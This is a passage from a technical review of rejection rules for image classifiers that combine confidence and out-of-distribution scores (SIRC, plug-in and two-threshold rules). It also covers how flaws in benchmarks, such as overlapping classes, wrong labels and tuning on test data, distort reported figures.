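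Narasimhan and colleagues also tested what happens when the OOD inputs in the unlabelled mixture differ from those in the test. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, weighted accepting an OOD input three times as heavily as accepting an error, and measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (multiplied here by 1,000; lower is better). On pictures of house numbers, MSP had an area of 307. Their learned method reached 221 when the mixture also contained house numbers, even though only a tenth of it was OOD. When nine-tenths of the mixture came from OpenImages, a varied collection of photographs, the area was 315, worse than MSP. The black-box method with Residual, which needs no unlabelled data, reached 205. On pictures of places, however, the OpenImages mixture lowered the area from 338 to 182. Unlabelled data are therefore valuable when the OOD inputs they contain resemble those the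 classifier later meets, but can be harmful when they do not.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis had proposed a combination before either group derived the optimal rule. Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) starts from a softmax-based score $S_1$, such as MSP, and adds information from a second score $S_2$, such as the feature norm or Residual:

$$C=-(S_1^{\max}-S_1)\bigl(1+\exp(-b\,(S_2-a))\bigr).$$

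$S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $S_1$, which is 1 for MSP, so the first bracket measures doubt about the label. The second bracket scales that doubt up when $S_2$ is unusually low. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ and $b$ without OOD data: $a$ is the mean of $S_2$ on in-distribution data minus three standard deviations, and $b$ is one over the standard deviation.

Take an input with an MSP of 0.9. If $S_2$ is at its mean, it lies three standard deviations above $a$, and

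$$C=-0.1\times(1+e^{-3})\approx-0.105 .$$

The second score has changed almost nothing. If $S_2$ lies five standard deviations below its mean, it is two below $a$, and

$$C=-0.1\times(1+e^{2})\approx-0.84 .$$

This input now ranks the same as one with an MSP of 0.20 and an average $S_2$. With an MSP of 0.99, the same low $S_2$ gives $C\approx-0.084$, about the same score as an input with an MSP of 0.92 and an average $S_2$. The penalty shrinks as the MSP approaches 1, and it disappears if the MSP rounds to exactly 1.

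Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC for a second score, $S_2$, that is lower for OOD inputs but does not help to separate errors from correct predictions. Adding $S_2$ to the first score, $S_1$, as ViM does, means that variation in $S_2$ among in-distribution inputs can disturb the ranking of errors relative to correct predictions. Multiplying the two scores, as Gradnorm does, also makes the ranking depend on where $S_2$ has its zero. Suppose one input has $S_1=0.9$ and $S_2=10$, and another has $S_1=0.8$ and $S_2=12$. The products are 9 and 9.6, so the second input ranks higher. Adding 100 to both values of $S_2$ changes the products to 99 and 89.6, which reverses the order.

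These are the pairwise figures for the ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, from Xia and Bouganis. The OOD columns again average nine datasets.

| Score | AUROC, misclassified | FPR, misclassified | AUROC, OOD | FPR, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 52.1% | 91.0% | 43.3% |
| SIRC, MSP with feature norm | 90.3% | 52.7% | 91.5% | 40.3% |
| SIRC, MSP with Residual | 90.4% | 52.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
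| SIRC, entropy with Residual | 90.1% | 54.0% | 93.4% | 30.1% |

SIRC keeps almost all of MSP's ability to detect misclassified familiar images, whereas energy and ViM lost eight to ten points of AUROC. The version of SIRC that uses entropy accepts about 36 more misclassified images than MSP per 10,000 familiar images, but 132 fewer OOD images per 1,000. At 95% recall, if both kinds of mistake count equally, it has a lower error rate than MSP once there are about 270 OOD images per 10,000 familiar ones, compared with 4,200 for energy.

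Much of the average gain again comes from random noise. With MSP and Residual, SIRC lowers the FPR for noise from 57% to 11%. Without the noise images, its average FPR is 38.0%, against 41.6% for MSP. It accepts 60.0% of images from related ImageNet classes and MSP accepts 59.7%, so it gains nothing where novel images most resemble familiar ones. SIRC does little harm where the second score is misleading. On the colonoscopy video, using it to add Residual to entropy raised the FPR only from 17.6% to 18.1%. In the longer version of their paper, Xia and Bouganis report that each second score helps with some OOD sets and not others. They extend the method to use several second scores at once, which makes the gains more consistent.

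### Why the theory favours adding and the experiments often favour SIRC

The optimal rule adds two quantities, which is compatible with Xia and Bouganis's finding that adding two scores harms error detection, because the two sums have different terms. A density ratio is close to zero for most familiar inputs, so adding it barely changes their order. A feature norm varies among familiar inputs, so adding it can reorder them. If $S_2$ were first converted into an estimate of the density ratio, such as $\exp(-b(S_2-a))$, the sum would also follow MSP at high $S_2$ and depart from it at low $S_2$, much as SIRC does.

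SIRC and the optimal rule still differ on confident predictions. SIRC ranks inputs by $r+r\exp(-b(S_2-a))$, where $r$ is one minus the MSP, so the novelty term is multiplied by the doubt about the label. The optimal rule has no such factor and can reject an input with an MSP near 1 because of $g$ alone. Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues both describe SIRC as suboptimal for this reason.

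How much this increases the risk depends on the settings. When Franc and colleagues gave both formulas a ratio learned from pure OOD data, SIRC with its default $a$ and $b$ had an average risk of 13.2% on SSB-hard, against 6.1% for the sum. After they tuned both formulas on the test set, the figures were 6.6% and 5.9%, and SIRC had a slightly lower risk on NINCO (6.61% against 6.67%). Most of SIRC's deficit therefore came from default settings meant for another kind of score, not from the shape of its formula.

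The optimal formula can be worse than doing nothing when the estimate of novelty is poor. Narasimhan and colleagues compared the formula with SIRC on ImageNet, using the same second scores in both. The table shows the area under the risk–coverage curve, times 1,000, for four of their eight OOD sets.

| OOD set | MSP | SIRC, feature norm | Plug-in, feature norm | SIRC, Residual | Plug-in, Residual |
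|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 241 | 248 | 337 | 178 | 145 |
| Colorectal tissue | 218 | 220 | 283 | 161 | 149 |
| Textures | 220 | 226 | 270 | 219 | 252 |
| ImageNet-O | 325 | 313 | 333 | 327 | 378 |

With the feature norm, the plug-in rule did worse than MSP on all eight sets, while SIRC never differed from MSP by more than 12. With Residual, the plug-in rule did better than SIRC on five sets and worse on three. SIRC is the safer choice for an engineer who has no OOD data and cannot check the second score. An engineer who has representative recorded inputs has good reason to estimate the ratio and use the optimal formula.

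### Two thresholds

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues use two separate scores, accepting an input only if its OOD score is at least $\tau_{\text{OOD}}$ and the confidence in its predicted label is at least $\tau_{\text{ID}}$. They argue that a single score can hardly reject both errors and novel inputs. In principle it can, because the optimal rule uses the single score $r+\beta g$ with a suitable weight $\beta$.

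On the graph of $r$ against $g$, two thresholds accept a rectangle, while the optimal rule accepts a triangle. With the costs used earlier, a rectangle with its corner at $r=0.15$ and $g=0.45$ just touches the optimal rule's boundary, $r+g/9=0.2$. This rectangle excludes an input with $r=0.01$ and $g=1$, although its $r+g/9$ is only 0.12. Stretching the rectangle to include that input would also accept one with $r=0.15$ and $g=1$, which the optimal rule rejects. But two thresholds use only the order of each score, so, unlike a sum, they don't require a feature distance and a probability to be on the same scale. They also show which test an input failed, which is useful if doubtful and novel inputs go to different people.

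Li and colleagues introduce two double-scoring (DS) measures for such rules. One of them, DS-F1, is the best F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, here the share of accepted inputs that are correctly classified, and recall, which they define as the number of correctly classified accepted inputs divided by the number of in-distribution inputs. F1 therefore equals twice the number of correctly classified accepted inputs, divided by the sum of the number of accepted inputs and the number of in-distribution inputs.

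In the ten-input example, seven inputs are in-distribution. The best single threshold, 0.60, accepts five correctly classified inputs, one misclassified input and one OOD input, so F1 is 10/14, or 71%. If a second score ranks every OOD input below every in-distribution one, a second threshold can reject the OOD input, and F1 rises to 10/13, or 77%. A perfect rule would reach only 10/12, or 83%, because the classifier's errors stay in the denominator even when they are rejected.

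For each level of coverage (the share of in-distribution inputs accepted), DS-AURC takes the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds achieves, and then averages those risks. The table gives results, multiplied by 1,000, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| OOD score | Alone, near | Alone, far | With MSP, near | With MSP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
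| MSP | 203 | 368 | 202 | 368 |
| ViM | 270 | 359 | 198 | 321 |
| GRAM | 536 | 549 | 201 | 313 |
| KNN | 221 | 347 | 197 | 335 |
| SIRC, entropy with feature norm | 198 | 350 | 196 | 348 |

Adding ViM to MSP lowers the far-OOD figure by 47 points but the near-OOD figure by only about 4. GRAM is useless alone but is the best partner for MSP on far-OOD inputs, which fits the earlier evidence that it carries different information. SIRC as a single score matches ViM with two thresholds on near-OOD inputs, but not on far-OOD inputs. On ImageNet with DeiT-B, combining the Mahalanobis score with MSP gave 226 on near-OOD images and 77 on far-OOD images, compared with 241 and 98 for MSP alone. The far-OOD gain is smaller in points than the best one on CIFAR-100, but both gains are larger in proportion, at about 6% for near-OOD and 21% for far-OOD.

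### Is the advantage of two thresholds real?

Li and colleagues prove that their double measures are never worse than the single ones and present this as a guarantee, but it follows from the definition. Setting one threshold below every score switches it off, so the search over pairs of thresholds includes every single-threshold rule. Pairing a score with random numbers would therefore also never do worse. The search also uses the test labels, so it can pick thresholds that happen to suit that sample. Pairing MSP with itself adds no information, yet the figure still improved from 202.6 to 202.4.

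One set of results does not satisfy the guarantee. The rule requires both scores to pass, so it makes no difference which one is called the "OOD score". Yet Li and colleagues report a near-OOD DS-AURC of 198 with MSP as the label score and ViM as the OOD score, and 673 with the roles swapped. They conclude that ViM is a poor measure of confidence in the label. It is, but under their definition the two figures should still be equal, and neither should exceed the 270 of ViM alone. The difference must come from how they processed the scores or searched the thresholds, which is a reason for some caution about the other double-score figures.

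A better test is to choose the thresholds on one dataset and apply them to another. Li and colleagues did this once, with MSP and ReAct. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested on CIFAR-100 test images with handwritten digits as the OOD data.

| Rule | F1, thresholds from validation data | F1, best thresholds in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
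| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The two-threshold rule beat ReAct alone by 1.1 points. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, it would have reached 31.9, almost six points more than it achieved, so the choice of thresholds mattered much more than adding the second score. ReAct alone with the right threshold would have beaten the two scores with their validation thresholds. The MSP threshold in the pair was 0.93 on the validation data and 0.37 in hindsight. This single experiment tested one pair of scores and reported no spread across training runs, so it supports a small advantage at most.

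### A better classifier can help more than a second score

Li and colleagues also propose a training method, SURE+. It trains on blends of two images and on images mixed with textures, uses an optimiser that seeks solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm, and averages the weights over the course of training. It builds on their earlier method SURE, which they had designed to catch errors. The separate figures show why SURE needed revision. With MSP as the score on CIFAR-100, these were the results:

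| Training | Accuracy | AURC for errors | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 62 | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| SURE | 80.6% | 45 | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 39 | 82.1% | 83.0% |

SURE improved error detection but made novel inputs harder to detect. SURE+ improved every figure. It lowered the AURC by 22 points. About 10 of those points come from higher accuracy, which reduces the lowest possible AURC from 28 to 18, and the rest come from better ranking. The AUROCs here are the usual pooled ones, so higher accuracy also raises them a little.

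On the joint test with near-OOD images, SURE+ lowered the AURC of plain MSP from 203 to 173, while adding the best second score to the ordinary classifier lowered it to 196. On far-OOD images the two approaches were about equal, at 314 and 313, and combining them, with KNN as the second score, lowered the AURC to 253. SURE+ also helped a much larger network, DINOv3, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.5%, and the joint AURC of MSP fell from 168 to 156 on near-OOD images and from 48 to 38 on far-OOD images.

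### Pairwise figures for a rule with two scores

SIRC and the plug-in rules give each input one score, so an evaluator can compute their pairwise AUROCs and false positive rates as before. If the weight on $g$ changes with the costs or the required recall, each weight gives a separate ranking with its own values of these metrics.

A pair of thresholds does not rank the inputs, so there is no AUROC to compute until someone decides how the thresholds move together. One input may have the higher MSP and another the better OOD score, and which of them the rule accepts depends on both thresholds. One solution is to convert each score to its percentile among correct validation inputs and give every input the lower of its two percentiles. This number is at least $t$ exactly when both percentiles are, so it works as a single score with ordinary pairwise AUROCs. DS-AURC can't be converted this way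 because it uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, and the rule may accept an input at 60% coverage but reject it at 70%.

With two thresholds, the FPR at 95% recall is also no longer a single value, because many pairs of thresholds accept 95% of the correct inputs. Some pairs set a stricter threshold on MSP and others on the OOD score. On the ResNet-50 of Xia and Bouganis, MSP alone accepts fewer misclassified inputs than ViM alone but more OOD inputs. A pair of thresholds can fall between these two results or improve on both, depending on whether the scores fail on the same inputs. The separate false positive rates don't show this, so an evaluator has to run the combined rule.

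As with a single threshold, the evaluator should fix both thresholds on validation data and report the weights given to different mistakes or the input mixture that guided the choice. With both thresholds fixed, the recall of correct inputs, the share of misclassified inputs accepted and the share of each OOD set accepted are well defined. If doubtful and novel inputs go to different people, the evaluator should also count how many inputs from each group failed each threshold, because a misclassified input that fails only the OOD threshold would go to the person looking for new classes.

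## How does the choice of test data change the figures?

A pairwise AUROC or false positive rate (FPR) is only meaningful if the test images are in the right groups. Several popular OOD sets contain many pictures of familiar classes, and a rule that correctly accepts those pictures gets a worse FPR. Other sets have flaws that make their images easy to recognise as novel. Even without these problems, the figures depend on how closely the novel classes resemble the familiar ones, and on how the evaluator groups images that show familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions.

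### Familiar classes in the OOD set

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the OOD sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet classifiers. These are some of the shares that showed an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes:

| OOD set | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
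| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the out-of-distribution and in-distribution classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, an image shows an in-distribution object that its label doesn't mention, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped" in Textures. One photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a false positive. A weaker network classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the rule rejected the answer, which counted as a success.

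Suppose that 40% of the images in an OOD set show familiar classes, and that the classifier labels these images correctly and scores them like any other correct input. A threshold that accepts 95% of correct inputs then also accepts 95% of these images, so the measured FPR cannot fall below 38%, even if the rule rejects every novel image. An AUROC of 95% on the novel images would be measured as 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 95% = 77%. The gap between any two detectors would also shrink by 40%. The real effect is usually smaller, because the familiar object may be small or half hidden.

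Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect with a vision transformer. Removing the images of familiar objects from Species lowered the FPR by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score, so the difference between the two scores was larger without those images. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the "false positives" on Species contained familiar objects.

Zhang and colleagues kept 980 of SSB-hard's 1,000 classes in their ImageNet benchmark, so most of the overlap must remain. The results of Franc and colleagues on that set therefore probably understate how well their scores reject novel images.

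Comparing class names removes only some of the overlap between OOD test sets and the in-distribution classes. Kim and colleagues used a dictionary of related words to drop overlapping classes from their far-OOD sets, which cut one collection of places from 365 classes to 82. Xia and Bouganis still found in-distribution examples in several sets from this benchmark and another, and excluded them. The images that need removing also depend on which classes are in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet for their CIFAR-10 benchmark. For CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report that 2,502 overlapping images were removed from the near-OOD data and 1,305 from the far-OOD data.

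Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that someone has to look at every image, and they built NINCO, which has 64 classes, that way. They could include northern elephant seals, which lack the ears of ImageNet's "sea lion", but had to exclude Sumatran orangutans because one of the names for an ImageNet class is simply "orangutan". *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set, which has 31,807 images.

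Sometimes an entire class is wrongly labelled out-of-distribution. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on a collection of documents, so the "novel" document scored as more familiar than the known one in about two-thirds of pairs. The novel class was "memo", but the model had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. If the classifier labelled the memos correctly, a rejection rule was right to accept them. After Balachandran deleted memos from the training data and retrained the model, the same detector reached 0.911, and KNN rose from 0.634 to 0.924.

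Balachandran also proposes a check for leaked classes that needs no retraining. It fits a simple linear classifier, with labels, to tell the suspect class from the others. If the classifier succeeds almost perfectly while every detector without those labels stays below an AUROC of 0.65, the class has probably leaked into the training data. In a controlled test, the check caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm on 32 clean settings. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, which Balachandran attributes to the pair's difficulty rather than to a leak.

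### Wrong test labels

Labelling mistakes do similar damage to the misclassified group. If a picture of a lion carries the label "tiger" and the classifier answers "lion", the evaluator counts a correct prediction as an error. Let $\eta$ be the share of wrong test labels and $a$ the classifier's true accuracy. If the mistakes are random and the classifier never happens to repeat them, the share of the misclassified group that is really correct is

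$$q=\frac{\eta a}{\eta a+1-a}.$$

If those predictions score like other correct ones, the measured AUROC for correct against misclassified inputs is $(1-q)A+q/2$, where $A$ is the true AUROC. The table assumes 10,000 test images, 1% wrong labels, a true AUROC of 95% and a true FPR of 20%.

| True accuracy | Real errors | Correct predictions counted as errors | Measured AUROC | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
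| 76% | 2,400 | 76 | 93.6% | 22% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 90 | 91.3% | 26% |
| 97% | 300 | 97 | 84.0% | 38% |

The same labels lower AUROC by about one point for the weakest classifier and eleven for the strongest. A comparison between classifiers can therefore mislead even if the score works equally well on all of them. Two scores compared on the same classifier should keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks.

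These calculations assume that label mistakes are random. Real ones probably cluster on unclear pictures, which tend to get lower confidence scores and so do less harm. But Traub and colleagues found ambiguous or wrong labels behind the most confident CIFAR-10 errors they examined, and those errors hurt an evaluation score most. Someone could check all 397 supposed errors of the classifier with 97% accuracy in an afternoon, but this would miss cases where the classifier and the label share the same mistake.

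### Images that are too easy, or too hard

A shrunken version of LSUN, a collection of scene pictures, long served as an OOD set for CIFAR classifiers. Kim and colleagues point out that poor resizing left artificial noise in these pictures. Earlier work they cite had shown that a simple smoothness measure, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, was enough to detect them. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the Mahalanobis score had a published AUROC of 98.2% on these pictures, but 51.8% on a version that Kim and colleagues resized properly, which is little better than guessing.

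The familiar data also changed, from all of CIFAR-100 to 40 of its classes, so the noise may not explain the whole drop. Tuning on OOD images is unlikely to explain the high figure, because *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports an AUROC of 97.9% for the Mahalanobis score on LSUN with a DenseNet network, without tuning the score on OOD images. An evaluator can test for such artefacts by processing familiar images in the same way. If their scores also fall, the detector is reacting to the processing.

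ImageNet-O has the opposite bias, because its makers chose images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tested MSP with a ResNet-50 on these images. At 95% recall of correctly classified inputs, MSP accepted all of them and ViM accepted 79%. MSP could hardly have done well on images selected to fool it, so the set is a poor basis for comparing it with other scores.

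### What counts as near?

Kim and colleagues defined near-OOD classes using a hierarchy that places a can opener near a plunger because both are hand tools, even though they look quite different. Kim and colleagues add that the need to detect near-OOD inputs depends on the task. For example, a classifier of dogs and cats can label a new dog breed as a dog, but a classifier of breeds should reject it.

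Zhang and colleagues also used meaning to define near-OOD sets for their CIFAR benchmarks, but they found it too ambiguous for ImageNet's thousand classes. For ImageNet, they called a set near if existing detectors did badly on it, so the near-OOD sets in this benchmark are harder by definition. This definition also mixes resemblance with other sources of difficulty. For example, detectors do badly on SSB-hard partly because so many of its pictures show familiar objects.

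Novel inputs can be harder to reject than misclassified familiar ones. Kim and colleagues found that near-OOD images on their larger benchmark got slightly higher MSPs than misclassified images, both from single networks and from an ensemble. Their AURCs, 283 for near-OOD images and 42 for errors, exaggerate the difference because there were about five times as many near-OOD images as errors. Even perfect rankings would have given 192 and 19. The pairwise AUROCs of Xia and Bouganis don't depend on how many inputs of each kind there are. For MSP on a ResNet-50, the AUROC was 85.6% for separating correctly classified inputs from images of related ImageNet classes, and 90.4% for separating them from errors.

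The likely reason is that misclassification selects for inputs with a low MSP. A classifier usually makes a mistake when a second listed class has nearly as much support as the first, which lowers the MSP. Near-OOD inputs aren't selected in this way. If a leopard looks a lot like a lion and hardly at all like a tiger, a lion-or-tiger classifier will be confident. Kim and colleagues saw this in their softmax outputs, which gave inputs from novel classes high probabilities for the familiar classes they resembled.

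### Averages over OOD sets

Papers often report the average AUROC over several OOD sets, which equals the AUROC on a mixture with the same number of images from each set. Over the nine sets of Xia and Bouganis, energy's average was about one point higher than MSP's. Only one of the nine contained related ImageNet classes, and on that set MSP scored 85.6% and energy 82.0%. On the other eight together, energy scored 93.3% and MSP 91.7%. If related classes made up more than about 31% of the novel inputs, rather than a ninth, MSP would have the higher average.

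Reporting separate averages for near-OOD and far-OOD sets reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images as NINCO. Averaging the two AUROCs gives each set half the weight, while pooling the images gives SSB-hard 89% of the weight.

### Familiar classes in changed conditions

A pencil sketch of a lion belongs to a listed class, but a classifier trained on photographs may or may not recognise it. Researchers have dealt with such inputs in three ways. Some count all of them as OOD. Others count all of them as in-distribution, as Zhang and colleagues do in what they call full-spectrum detection. Averly and Chao propose that the rule should accept a changed input if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. They point out that the first approach amounts to assuming that the classifier gets every changed input wrong, and the second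 that it gets every one right.

Neither assumption fits real classifiers. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labelled 24% of sketches and 36% of "renditions" such as paintings, cartoons and toys. A version of CLIP that had not been trained specifically on ImageNet got 61% of the renditions right, slightly more than its 60% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* supports the same approach for a different reason. It argues that the true label is enough to tell whether the classifier was wrong, while nobody can say how much blur turns a picture into an outlier.

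Averly and Chao set a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary ImageNet images that were classified correctly, then applied it to changed images. The table shows the results, with the last column derived from their other figures. Cells with two numbers give MSP first and energy second.

| Test images | Accuracy | Correct predictions accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
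| Ordinary ImageNet | 76% | 95% / 95% | 62% / 75% | 17% / 20% |
| Newly collected photographs | 72% | 94% / 94% | 61% / 72% | 20% / 23% |
| Sketches | 24% | 80% / 72% | 34% / 26% | 57% / 53% |
| Renditions | 36% | 86% / 46% | 34% / 4% | 41% / 14% |

Averly and Chao conclude that MSP often beats more advanced scores at finding errors, on both ordinary and changed images. For changed images they use F1, with recall counted over the correct predictions only. On renditions, MSP has an F1 of 70% and energy 60%, but the answers accepted with MSP are wrong three times as often as those accepted with energy. Energy rejects most of the renditions, whether the predictions are right or wrong, so the same threshold gives very different rules for the two scores. A stricter threshold would also lower MSP's error rate, so these figures alone don't show which score ranks renditions better.

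The table also contains the best argument for treating all changed inputs as OOD. An engineer who chose MSP and measured a 17% error rate on ordinary photographs would see it rise to 57% on sketches, and the score would not indicate the increase. Where that increase would be dangerous, rejecting all changed inputs may be safer. The share of correct classifications lost depends on the size of the change. Rejecting every sketch would lose the 24% that the classifier gets right, but rejecting every newly collected photograph would lose 72%, to avoid an error rate only three points higher than usual.

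Counting all changed inputs as in-distribution makes less sense when evaluating a rejection rule. Zhang and colleagues report that full-spectrum detection is a significant challenge for every method they tested. Some of that difficulty may come from changed images that the classifier gets wrong, because giving such an image a low score lowers the AUROC even though the rule should reject it. If an evaluator reports correct and misclassified changed inputs as two extra groups, readers can count the misclassified ones either as in-distribution or as inputs to reject.

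### Tuning on OOD data

Many detectors have tunable settings, such as ODIN's temperature (the constant that divides the logits) and how much it changes the input. According to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier papers tuned such settings on the OOD test images, which makes the results too optimistic. Their benchmark uses separate validation images from classes that do not appear in the test. These images come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR classifiers and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet classifiers. But the rest of each collection remains in the test, so a detector may still benefit from settings that suit the collection's style.

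Kim and colleagues tuned ODIN on outside images that shared no classes with their test sets. On the larger benchmark they ended up with a temperature of 10 and no alteration of the input. Their search included a temperature of 1 with no alteration, which is simply MSP, so the chosen setting must have done at least as well as MSP on the validation images. On the test images the advantage mostly vanished:

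| Figure | MSP | Tuned ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, near-OOD | 77.5% | 77.4% |
| AUROC, food | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| AUROC, objects | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| AUROC, places | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| AURC for errors (lower is better) | 42 | 45 |

The worse AURC comes partly from how the settings were chosen, as well as from the mismatch between validation and test images. Kim and colleagues chose the settings of OOD detectors by their AUROC for OOD detection, and Li and colleagues chose the settings with the highest AUROC on a mix of in-distribution and OOD validation images. This AUROC increases when misclassified inputs get higher scores, so a search for a rejection rule's settings should count those inputs among the ones to reject. The in-distribution validation data already include the labels needed for this.
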